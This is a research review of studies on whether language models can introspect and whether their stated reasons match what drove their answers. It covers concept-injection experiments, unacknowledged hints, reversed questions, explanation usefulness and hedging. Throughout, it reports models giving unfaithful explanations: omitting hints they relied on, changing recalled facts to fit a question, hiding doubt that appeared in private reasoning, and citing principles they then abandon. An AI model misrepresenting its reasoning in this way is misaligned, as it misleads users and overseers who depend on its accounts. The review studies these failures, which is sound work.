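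When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, the model named the right concept much less often. This suggests that many of its correct answers came from the injection pushing it toward a word as it wrote, without the model recognizing the concept.

Wrong guesses also came earlier in the reply than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the injection needs time to overcome the model's default guesses. An immediate answer from a model may therefore be only the word it produces by default. With eyewitnesses, by contrast, delayed answers tend to be wrong.

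Some of the detections may also be false. At many layers, the models were as likely to say yes when asked about an injection into a different model as when asked about one into themselves. Even at a layer where this problem was small, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detections are real. But Lindsey's unrelated questions might not have revealed this problem, because the model may become more likely to say yes only to questions that resemble the one about injected thoughts.

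Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior. A model can correctly report the disturbance even if everything else in its report is wrong.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found even less access in smaller models. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models while they worked on standard test questions, for example by setting some activations to zero or replacing them. After each altered run, and after a matching sham run with no alteration, Ferrara asked the model whether its computation had changed. The study includes more than 78,000 measurements.

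No model reliably did better than chance. The most precise estimate comes from 11,216 pairs of runs with the models Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their reports separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The difference isn't meaningful, because a reasonable change in how Ferrara scored unusable replies reversed it.

The two models failed in opposite ways. In a smaller set of runs, Qwen always reported that nothing had changed. Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs but also in 89.5% of unaltered runs, so its reports did little to distinguish the two.

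Information about the alterations was in the network, but the ordinary models' answers didn't convey it. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell altered runs from unaltered ones using the activations. At the altered layer, it was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, with chance at 50%. At later layers it made no errors on 48 test examples. A copy of Qwen that Ferrara had trained to report such changes got all 200 of its test runs right, so the test was sensitive enough to pick up accurate reports.

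Qwen's stated confidence partly reflected whether a run had been altered. Qwen gave the same answer in all 94 altered and 96 unaltered runs with usable replies, but its average confidence was 62% in the altered runs and 86% in the unaltered ones. Confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572–0.723).

That is a weak cue, and Ferrara found it by looking for the largest effect among eight models without correcting for the number of comparisons. It also doesn't show that Qwen noticed anything, since the alteration may have disrupted whatever computation produced the confidence figure. But the cue can be informative without being a report, just as a pause can help a listener judge a witness's answer without being a statement about the strength of the witness's memory. Only Qwen's confidence figure varied with whether there had been an alteration, so someone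 who read just its "no" would have missed the cue.

These results are compatible with Lindsey's. Ferrara's models have at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Lindsey found the clearest signs of access in the most capable models he tested. Ferrara also mostly damaged or replaced activations, while Lindsey added meaningful concepts, which he found were easier for models to detect than random patterns. A model might be able to notice a thought about bread but not that part of its computation is missing.

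The prompt may also explain some negative results. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, then removed them before asking about them. The model could succeed only by using traces that remained in its stored activations. With a basic prompt, it appeared to have no access to these traces, as an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might be able to detect earlier internal states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

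The researchers also estimated what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. With an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Like Ferrara's probes, this suggests that a model can carry information about a change and still deny that anything happened. A confident "no" is therefore weak evidence that the model has nothing to report.

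The prompt's effect is hard to interpret, though. The same document lowered a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Falsely telling the Qwen model that the researchers had retrained it worked about as well as accurately describing the injection, so the model probably couldn't identify what they had done to it. Injections also changed its answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, sometimes more than they changed its answers about injections. Part of their effect may be to make the model more likely to answer yes when it is unsure.

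Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that the signal is more specific than that, because the model's late layers often indicated which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With one prompt, these layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to give it as an answer, whether or not the model recognizes it.

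## How often do a model's stated reasons match what drove its answer?

Researchers can also test a model's explanations from the outside, by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models this way by inserting single words. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It first gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text doesn't settle the question. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. It explained that he was sweeping the ground, which implies being outdoors. But he was sweeping the ground in the first version too, so this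 can't be what changed the answer.

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to word a prompt so that it biases the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the source of the bias. This approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models' explanations could leave it out.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Many later studies put a hint in the prompt. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, gave mathematics and logic problems to two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 17.5% right without a hint. When the prompt contained the correct answer, labeled as restricted data, it got 70.8% right but acknowledged the hint in only 3.1% of its responses. Accuracy rose by 53 percentage points, so the hint must have changed at least half of the answers without being acknowledged.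 The hint's wording may explain some of these omissions, because it included a request that a research assistant delete the line before prompting the model. But GPT-4o also acknowledged a hint attributed to a professor in only 4.2% of its responses, though that hint raised its accuracy to 47.9%.

Gemini never acknowledged the professor's answer on these problems, although its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 94.4%. When the professor gave an arithmetic expression that had to be worked out, Gemini acknowledged it 78% of the time, but its accuracy was only 75.3%. A likely reason it acknowledged the expression more often is that a model has to write out an expression to evaluate it, but can copy a finished answer without showing any work.

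A model may mention a hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer the user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 88% of cases and the final answer in 33%. In more than half of cases, only the chain of thought mentioned it.

These figures depend on what counts as a mention. The study looked for keywords, and a model can repeat a word from a hint without admitting it followed it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) counted phrases as general as "note that" as acknowledgments. Rules like these probably make explanations look more faithful than they are.

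The opposite error is also possible, because an edit can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma, which nobody would expect an explanation to mention, sometimes changes a model's output, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open-weight models choose among several candidates, such as films, and name a fact missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying that fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one of three designs, the relevant sentence was significantly more likely to change the model's choice (odds ratio 3.57), which suggests that the stated reason mattered. But this result did not replicate with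 a second set of models. Even the irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had criticized than in one it hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

### The same question in reverse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compare two things in opposite directions, such as whether book A is longer than book B and whether book B is longer than book A. The correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. Each model answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

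When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually also answered no, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Other models changed the facts instead. Gemini 1.5 Pro put the novel *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages in both versions of a question comparing it with *The Great Hunt*. But it usually gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages when asked whether that book was longer and around 600 when asked whether it was shorter, which let it answer yes both times.

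The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned toward yes or toward no across all questions of that type, and its errors went in the same direction as that lean.

The highest rate among the 15 models was 13.49%, for GPT-4o-mini. The lowest was 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before its reply. The researchers also repeated the test on five models and let them answer "N/A" if neither yes nor no was clearly right.

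| Model | Unfaithful pairs | With "N/A" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0.06% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% | 2.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.03% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 4.76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.81% |

In some pairs, reversing the question may have changed which facts the model recalled, and the model may then have reasoned honestly from those facts. But among the eight models with the most unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs involved a change of argument without a change in the recalled facts. In one Llama model, activations from before it began to reason also partly predicted its lean toward yes or no.

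The low rates show that better models rarely contradict themselves this blatantly on ordinary factual questions, not that 99.96% of a model's explanations are faithful. The test detects only a bias toward yes or no that is strong enough to make most answers to one of the questions wrong. A model that knows both page counts will usually answer both questions correctly, and the test then reveals little about whether its explanations are faithful. The lowest rates may not even reflect real unfaithfulness, since the researchers estimate that about 2% of the question pairs remain ambiguous, far more than the 0.04% counted as unfaithful.

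### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Tests of faithfulness that rely on models' errors stop working as models make fewer of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They propose a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

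Researchers gave 18 models yes-or-no style decisions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. Each model answered and explained its answer. The researchers then paired each case with another that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure, except in a dataset of moral dilemmas, where they paired cases differently. There were 7,000 pairs in all. Five other language models were given the original case and the first model's answer, and predicted its answer to the new case, once with its explanation of the original answer and once without.

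The measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.30, meaning the explanation removes 30% of the prediction errors. An explanation that makes the predictions worse has a negative NSG.

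All 18 models had a positive average NSG, ranging from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. The average NSG was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations scored −30%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also made human participants more confident and better at predicting a model's answers.

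These gains don't by themselves show that a model knows its own reasons, because any sensible discussion of a case might improve predictions. For example, the predicting models expected too many answers to change when they had no explanations, and the explanations roughly halved this error for three of the five. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The table gives the average NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

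| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations helped more than another model's in every family, but the other model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. This resembles the experiment on job applicants, in which people's reports of their own reasons closely matched observers' guesses.

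One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would quit. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there less than two years, while Sonnet's focused on her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the second case, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet did not, as their explanations would suggest. All five models that tried to predict these answers were right when given the explanation from the model they were predicting, and wrong when given the other model's explanation.

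Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, but it may come from a model's general tendencies, as with models' predictions of their own behavior. A model that usually treats short tenure as a warning sign will tend both to mention it and to act on it.

### The swerving car

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predicting models get the next answer wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and about 6–9% for the proprietary models they list. The definition doesn't require that the predictions would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

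In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying that swerving would deliberately redirect the car into pedestrians and that keeping to the current path is generally preferable. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle against actively causing harm.

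The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. The principle against swerving applies equally to this version, but both models chose to swerve. Only the victims' sex had changed, and neither model had given it as a reason for its first choice.

Both explanations are fluent and would persuade many readers, and nothing in either suggests that the model would abandon its principle in the next case. Each model answered each version only once, so its choices may have been partly random. But randomness doesn't explain most of the prediction errors in the study. The researchers reran two models many times and calculated the highest possible NSG given how much the models' answers varied. The limits were 78% and 91%, while both models actually scored about 35%.

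### Reasons that are not enough

An explanation can improve predictions and still omit much of what determined the answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test whether explanations are sufficient, meaning they contain enough information to account for the output. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's low income. If it approves many others with equally low incomes, the explanation is insufficient, even if income influenced the decision.

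Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which other inputs are considered. Nguyen and colleagues had the model generate alternative inputs based on its explanation, so the test covered the cases the model treats as possible. They found that explanations were generally insufficient and that sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy.

This doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues, who measured how much an explanation helps rather than whether it is complete. Even with GPT-5.2's explanations, 18% of the predictions were wrong. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) also found explanations only partly informative. Models chose from a fixed list the three factors they said mattered most, and the researchers changed the inputs to measure each factor's influence. The models' rankings partly agreed with the measured ones, but their top three were not reliably the strongest.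 Because the list was fixed, vague wording can't explain the mismatch.

No single rate describes how often models' stated reasons are faithful. A model can do well on reversed questions and poorly on sufficiency because the tests measure different failures. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions, so conclusions about faithfulness vary across tasks and models.

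### Length and detail

Few studies seem to have tested directly whether the style of an explanation indicates its faithfulness. Most of the evidence is about length.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that length does not predict unfaithful reasoning, because the correlation across all their models is only 0.009. But a pooled correlation can hide a relationship within each model, since some models write much more than others. A correlation will also be small when very few cases are unfaithful. Their rank correlations for individual models can be converted to AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common unfaithful cases are. (AUROC is 0.5 + ρ/√(12p(1 − p)), where ρ is the rank correlation and p is the share of unfaithful cases.) Longer reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini (0.68), Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.71) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.88), while shorter reasoning was more likely to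 be unfaithful for DeepSeek V3 (0.34).

Length may thus be a useful cue for some models, though its direction varies between models. The subject matter could also explain the relationship. If comparing locations takes more words than comparing dates and also produces more contradictions, longer reasoning will look less faithful overall, even if length doesn't predict faithfulness among answers on the same subject.

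Mayne and colleagues found little relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and how much its explanation helped in predicting answers. In eight proprietary models, the correlations were all slightly negative, between −0.02 and −0.06. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users, which averaged 135 words, were better for predicting answers than the chains of thought, which averaged 722. This may be because the important factors were easier to find in the shorter text.

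A model that repeated the entire question in every explanation would get a perfect score on the basic test, because it would always mention whatever had changed its answer, but it would give no information about its reasons. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often an explanation mentions insertions that made no difference. Longer explanations tend to mention more insertions of both kinds.

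Short explanations score higher on measures that use correlation, but this is partly an artifact. Suppose 14 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. Short explanations mention 50% of the words that matter and 10% of those that don't, while long ones mention 90% and 50%. Both distinguish the two kinds of words equally well, with an AUROC of 0.70. But the correlation between whether a word is mentioned and whether it matters is 0.15 for the short explanations and 0.09 for the long ones, because words that matter are so rare that correlation heavily penalizes unnecessary mentions. Siegel and colleagues propose a measure based on AUROC for this reason. By that measure, larger models within each family gave more faithful explanations.

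### Confidence, coherence and hedges

Some direct evidence suggests that confidence is a good sign. Mayne and colleagues asked every model to label its confidence in its answer as high, medium or low. The last column of the table is calculated from their pooled accuracy figures.

| Stated confidence | Share of predictions | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
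| High | 40% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 37% |
| Medium | 58% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 32% |
| Low | 2% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 11% |

The explanations helped more when the model was more confident, even though its confident answers were no more likely to be correct. The difference in benefit between high and medium confidence was larger in some proprietary models. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised accuracy by 17 percentage points at high confidence and 9 at medium. Smaller open-weight models showed no consistent pattern.

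One possible reason is that an unsure model is close to switching answers, so small differences between cases affect its choice in ways that are hard to put into words. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model's initial belief was weak. But Nguyen and colleagues found that sufficiency was only weakly related to another measure of uncertainty, how evenly a model's probability was spread over possible outputs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a positive relationship between confidence and faithfulness in five of eight comparisons. The relationship was small where it was most consistent, and the paper advises measuring faithfulness for each decision. The explanations it studied rank the importance of words in the input instead of giving reasons in prose.

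Confidence labels differ from confident prose, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of whether hedging or coherence distinguishes faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) might make one possible, because it contains more than 1,000 expert-labeled chains of thought, including over 300 unfaithful ones. Someone could rate these for hedging and coherence and calculate an AUROC for each, but the results would be hard to interpret if writing style had influenced the experts' labels.

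The limited evidence about coherence comes from examples. Each of Gemini's arguments about the river and the salt flat makes sense alone, and only a reader who sees both would notice the problem. In another example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upward. The final answer was correct, but Claude's reasoning contains no such examination, and the confident phrase hid the missing proof. When the researchers showed Claude the step in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid.

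Hedges are hard to study because models may remove them before the user sees the explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the release dates of two Indian films. It answered yes in all 25 attempts when asked whether *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 but changed the other film's date to suit the question. Doubt about the dates appeared in its private reasoning in 32% of attempts, but never in its final responses. When the researchers turned off extended reasoning and asked only for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, it answered that it didn't have that information.

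Admitting ignorance can also prevent an unfaithful explanation, because a model that declines to answer has nothing to justify. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one response without a clear yes or no on 27.1% of the comparison questions. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the number of unfaithful pairs rose from two to nine. In about 80% of the pairs that were unfaithful at the higher limit, the model had sometimes declined to answer at the lower one. Nine pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that with extra reasoning the model sometimes invented a reason where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

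This kind of honesty doesn't raise a model's NSG score. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose." If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it couldn't help anyone predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether such an explanation is faithful. To find out, they would have to ask the model the same question many times and see whether its answers varied.

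## Do hedges and hesitation in a model's text mark its errors?

Most research on hedging in model text tests whether a model's answers are correct. This research bears only indirectly on self-explanations, because an answer key can show who wrote a novel but not why an agent deleted a database. A model's wording could also reflect its knowledge of history fairly well but its knowledge of itself poorly.

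In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight open-weight models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with readings from linear probes for those states. Even where the ratings and readings had a significant positive relationship, the reading taken before the question explained, on average, only 2% of the variation in the ratings. The ratings are therefore poor evidence about the states the probes measured, though the probes may have missed whatever the models were rating.

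### Hedges in factual answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two forms. One form was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo led. The other left out the subject, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters marked each answer right or wrong and noted whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

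The models attempted 1,169 answers and got about 44% of them wrong. They hedged in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Wrong | Right | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40% |
| All attempted answers | 518 | 651 | 44% |

Hedged answers are wrong more often than answers overall, by 20 percentage points, while unhedged answers are wrong only 4 points less often. The second difference is small because unhedged answers make up 83% of the total, so their error rate can't be far from the overall rate. A hedge is therefore a useful warning, but fluency is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Across all the answers, hedges predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with about 0.63 for hedges in the yield-sign descriptions that Schooler and colleagues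 studied.

How likely a hedged answer is to be wrong depends on how often the model is wrong overall, so a hedged answer can still be more likely right than wrong. If a better model got 10% of its answers wrong but hedged right and wrong answers at the same rates as these five, about 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong, compared with about 9% of its unhedged ones.

The models' wording changed little when an incomplete question forced them to guess. They asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the question was about, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), but the difference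 could easily be chance. Hedging also rose among right answers, from 8.2% for complete questions to 16.4% for incomplete ones, so the extra hedges didn't help distinguish right guesses from wrong ones.

These figures depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some of the unhedged answers expressed mild doubt. The two raters often disagreed about hedging at first, and agreed fully only after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged the models from hedging. The share of wrong answers that contained a hedge varied across the five models, from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4 31B.

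Other experiments have found more hedging. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) graded the part of each answer that a model gave from its own knowledge. In both models tested, less certain wording was associated with lower accuracy, but a Qwen model used no hedge in 67% of its answers, compared with 29% for a Llama model. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), models often answered questions that had no answer. Claude pointed out a problem with the question but still answered it in 69.7% of those replies, compared with 60.4% for GPT and 42.2% for Phi. Models may detect flaws in a question more easily than flaws in their own knowledge.

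### Hedges in explanations

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying self-explanation. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons into categories, such as restating what a student had said or pressing a student for reasons, and briefly explained each choice. The researchers compared 30,300 of these labels with labels from trained educators.

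They report that explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to contain tentative words such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to contain words such as "think" and "realize". They interpret the tentative words as signs of uncertainty, and words like "think" as a performance of reflection that substitutes for missing evidence.

Their examples suggest a simpler explanation for some of this. In one wrong explanation, the teacher clarifies the idea that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". The doubt is about a floating object in the lesson, and the model's own view of the teacher's remark is unhedged. In another, "thinking" refers to the students' thinking. The researchers counted words with software that doesn't distinguish a model's own doubts from doubts the model describes. Remarks about tentative ideas may be harder to label. If so, tentative words would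 appear more often in wrong explanations even if the models never expressed doubt of their own.

Ahtisham and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from an explanation's words whether the label was right. It was correct for 81% of explanations it hadn't seen. The published results imply that always predicting the more common outcome would have been correct for about 54%. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from overlap between the training and test data, because a random split can put different models' explanations of the same remark in both.

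The classifier also used many cues besides hedges. For "restating", the word "verbatim" was associated with correct labels and "rephrase" with incorrect ones, since a teacher who rephrases a remark is no longer repeating it. A reader could catch that error by comparing the explanation with the category's definition, however confident the wording. Explanations of correct labels were also shorter in most categories. The classifier was least successful with Claude. The researchers warn that wrong explanations may become harder to detect as models' writing improves.

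Direct evidence from older models suggests that stated confidence doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Harsha and colleagues found in 2023 that models reported an average confidence of 94% in their chain-of-thought explanations, and that this figure barely varied with the quality of the explanation.

### "Wait" and "hmm"

A chain of thought often contains phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate", which sound like a person catching a mistake. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million chains of thought to see whether these moments led to better answers. They trained small models to solve mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car.

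The researchers used software to find cues such as "wait" in the chains of thought, then used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had abandoned one strategy for another. They added the second step because earlier studies had found that such words often appear without any real change of approach. By this stricter standard, only 6.3% of the chains of thought contained a change.

| Model and task | Contained a change | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
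|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper reports that the smallest model's overall accuracy was 2.6% when it changed its approach and 16.4% when it didn't. That comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. The mathematics results are better evidence. On those problems, the model was 18 percentage points less accurate when it changed its approach. The gap shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, so much of it arose because the model changed its approach more often on hard problems. In crosswords, changes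 were associated with higher accuracy, but the difference wasn't significant when the researchers compared attempts at the same puzzle.

A mathematics solution that contains a real change of approach is therefore more likely to be wrong, but most wrong solutions don't contain one. In the smallest model, such changes occurred in about 3.3% of wrong solutions and 1.2% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of only 0.51.

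The same researchers also ran the models again after a first attempt, adding the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt rather than from the added words. But the result shows that reconsidering can help, even though models that do so unprompted are usually already having difficulty with the problem.

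Hesitant words can also affect a model's confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in seven models' reasoning that predicted high or low confidence in the final answer. They mainly measured confidence by the probability the model gave its chosen option. Many of the same phrases were also predictive when they had the models generate a confidence figure instead.

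Phrases that sound hesitant to a human reader can go with higher confidence. In one model based on Qwen, "perhaps" alone went with lower confidence, but "option perhaps answer" and "answer wait let" went with higher confidence (the researchers removed common words before forming phrases). A model comparing options may write "wait" shortly before settling on one. Many phrases that strongly predicted confidence had little or no relationship with accuracy.

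To test for causation, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in six of the seven models, and they conclude that the phrases cause overconfidence. But the gap also narrowed in five models when they were told to use the phrases, and it should have widened if the conclusion were right. Any instruction about wording may have changed how the models approached the questions. Better evidence comes from a version where the software made the phrases less probable as the model wrote, which reduced overconfidence in several models. The effect may be real, but it doesn't mean that readers could use "wait" or "hmm" to spot errors.

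### Why models guess

Models learn to write fluently more easily than they learn individual facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why this happens even if the training text contains no errors. Grammar follows patterns that recur millions of times, but nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so a model can get the date wrong in an otherwise fluent sentence. In a simplified mathematical setting, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

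Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Both are sure of the answers to 60, and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that always guesses gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, while the one that says it doesn't know gets 60 right and none wrong.

| Scoring rule | Always guesses | Admits not knowing |
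|---|---|---|
| 1 point per correct answer | 70 | 60 |
| Also lose 1 point per error | 40 | 60 |
| Also lose 3 points per error | −20 | 60 |

Under the first rule, a guess can gain points but never lose them, however unlikely it is to be right. With a penalty of L points per error, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing therefore raises the average score only when p is above 50% for a penalty of 1, or above 75% for a penalty of 3.

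Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also describe a real pair of models similar to the two imaginary ones. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

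This scoring can also discourage developers from adopting methods that prevent errors. The researchers tried having a model answer each question twice and decline if its answers conflicted. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that deducted a point for each error. But it lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

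Telling models about the penalty helps, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The scoring argument shows that developers have a reason to build models that guess, but not how much of the guessing this explains. When a question was incomplete, Sadi and colleagues' models asked for clarification or declined to answer a third of the time, so the pressure to guess isn't overwhelming. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains confident wording, because a test that marks only the content of an answer would give "I think it was 1912" the same score as "It was 1912".

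### Why models sound sure

Preference training can explain the wording. To make a chatbot more helpful, developers collect judgments about which of two replies is better and train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged replies lower scores, this training can lead the chatbot to hedge less.

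Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how hedging affects the scores that five reward models give to answers. They compared replies such as "The answer is 12" with replies that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Ideally, a reward model would score the hedged reply higher only when the answer is wrong. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

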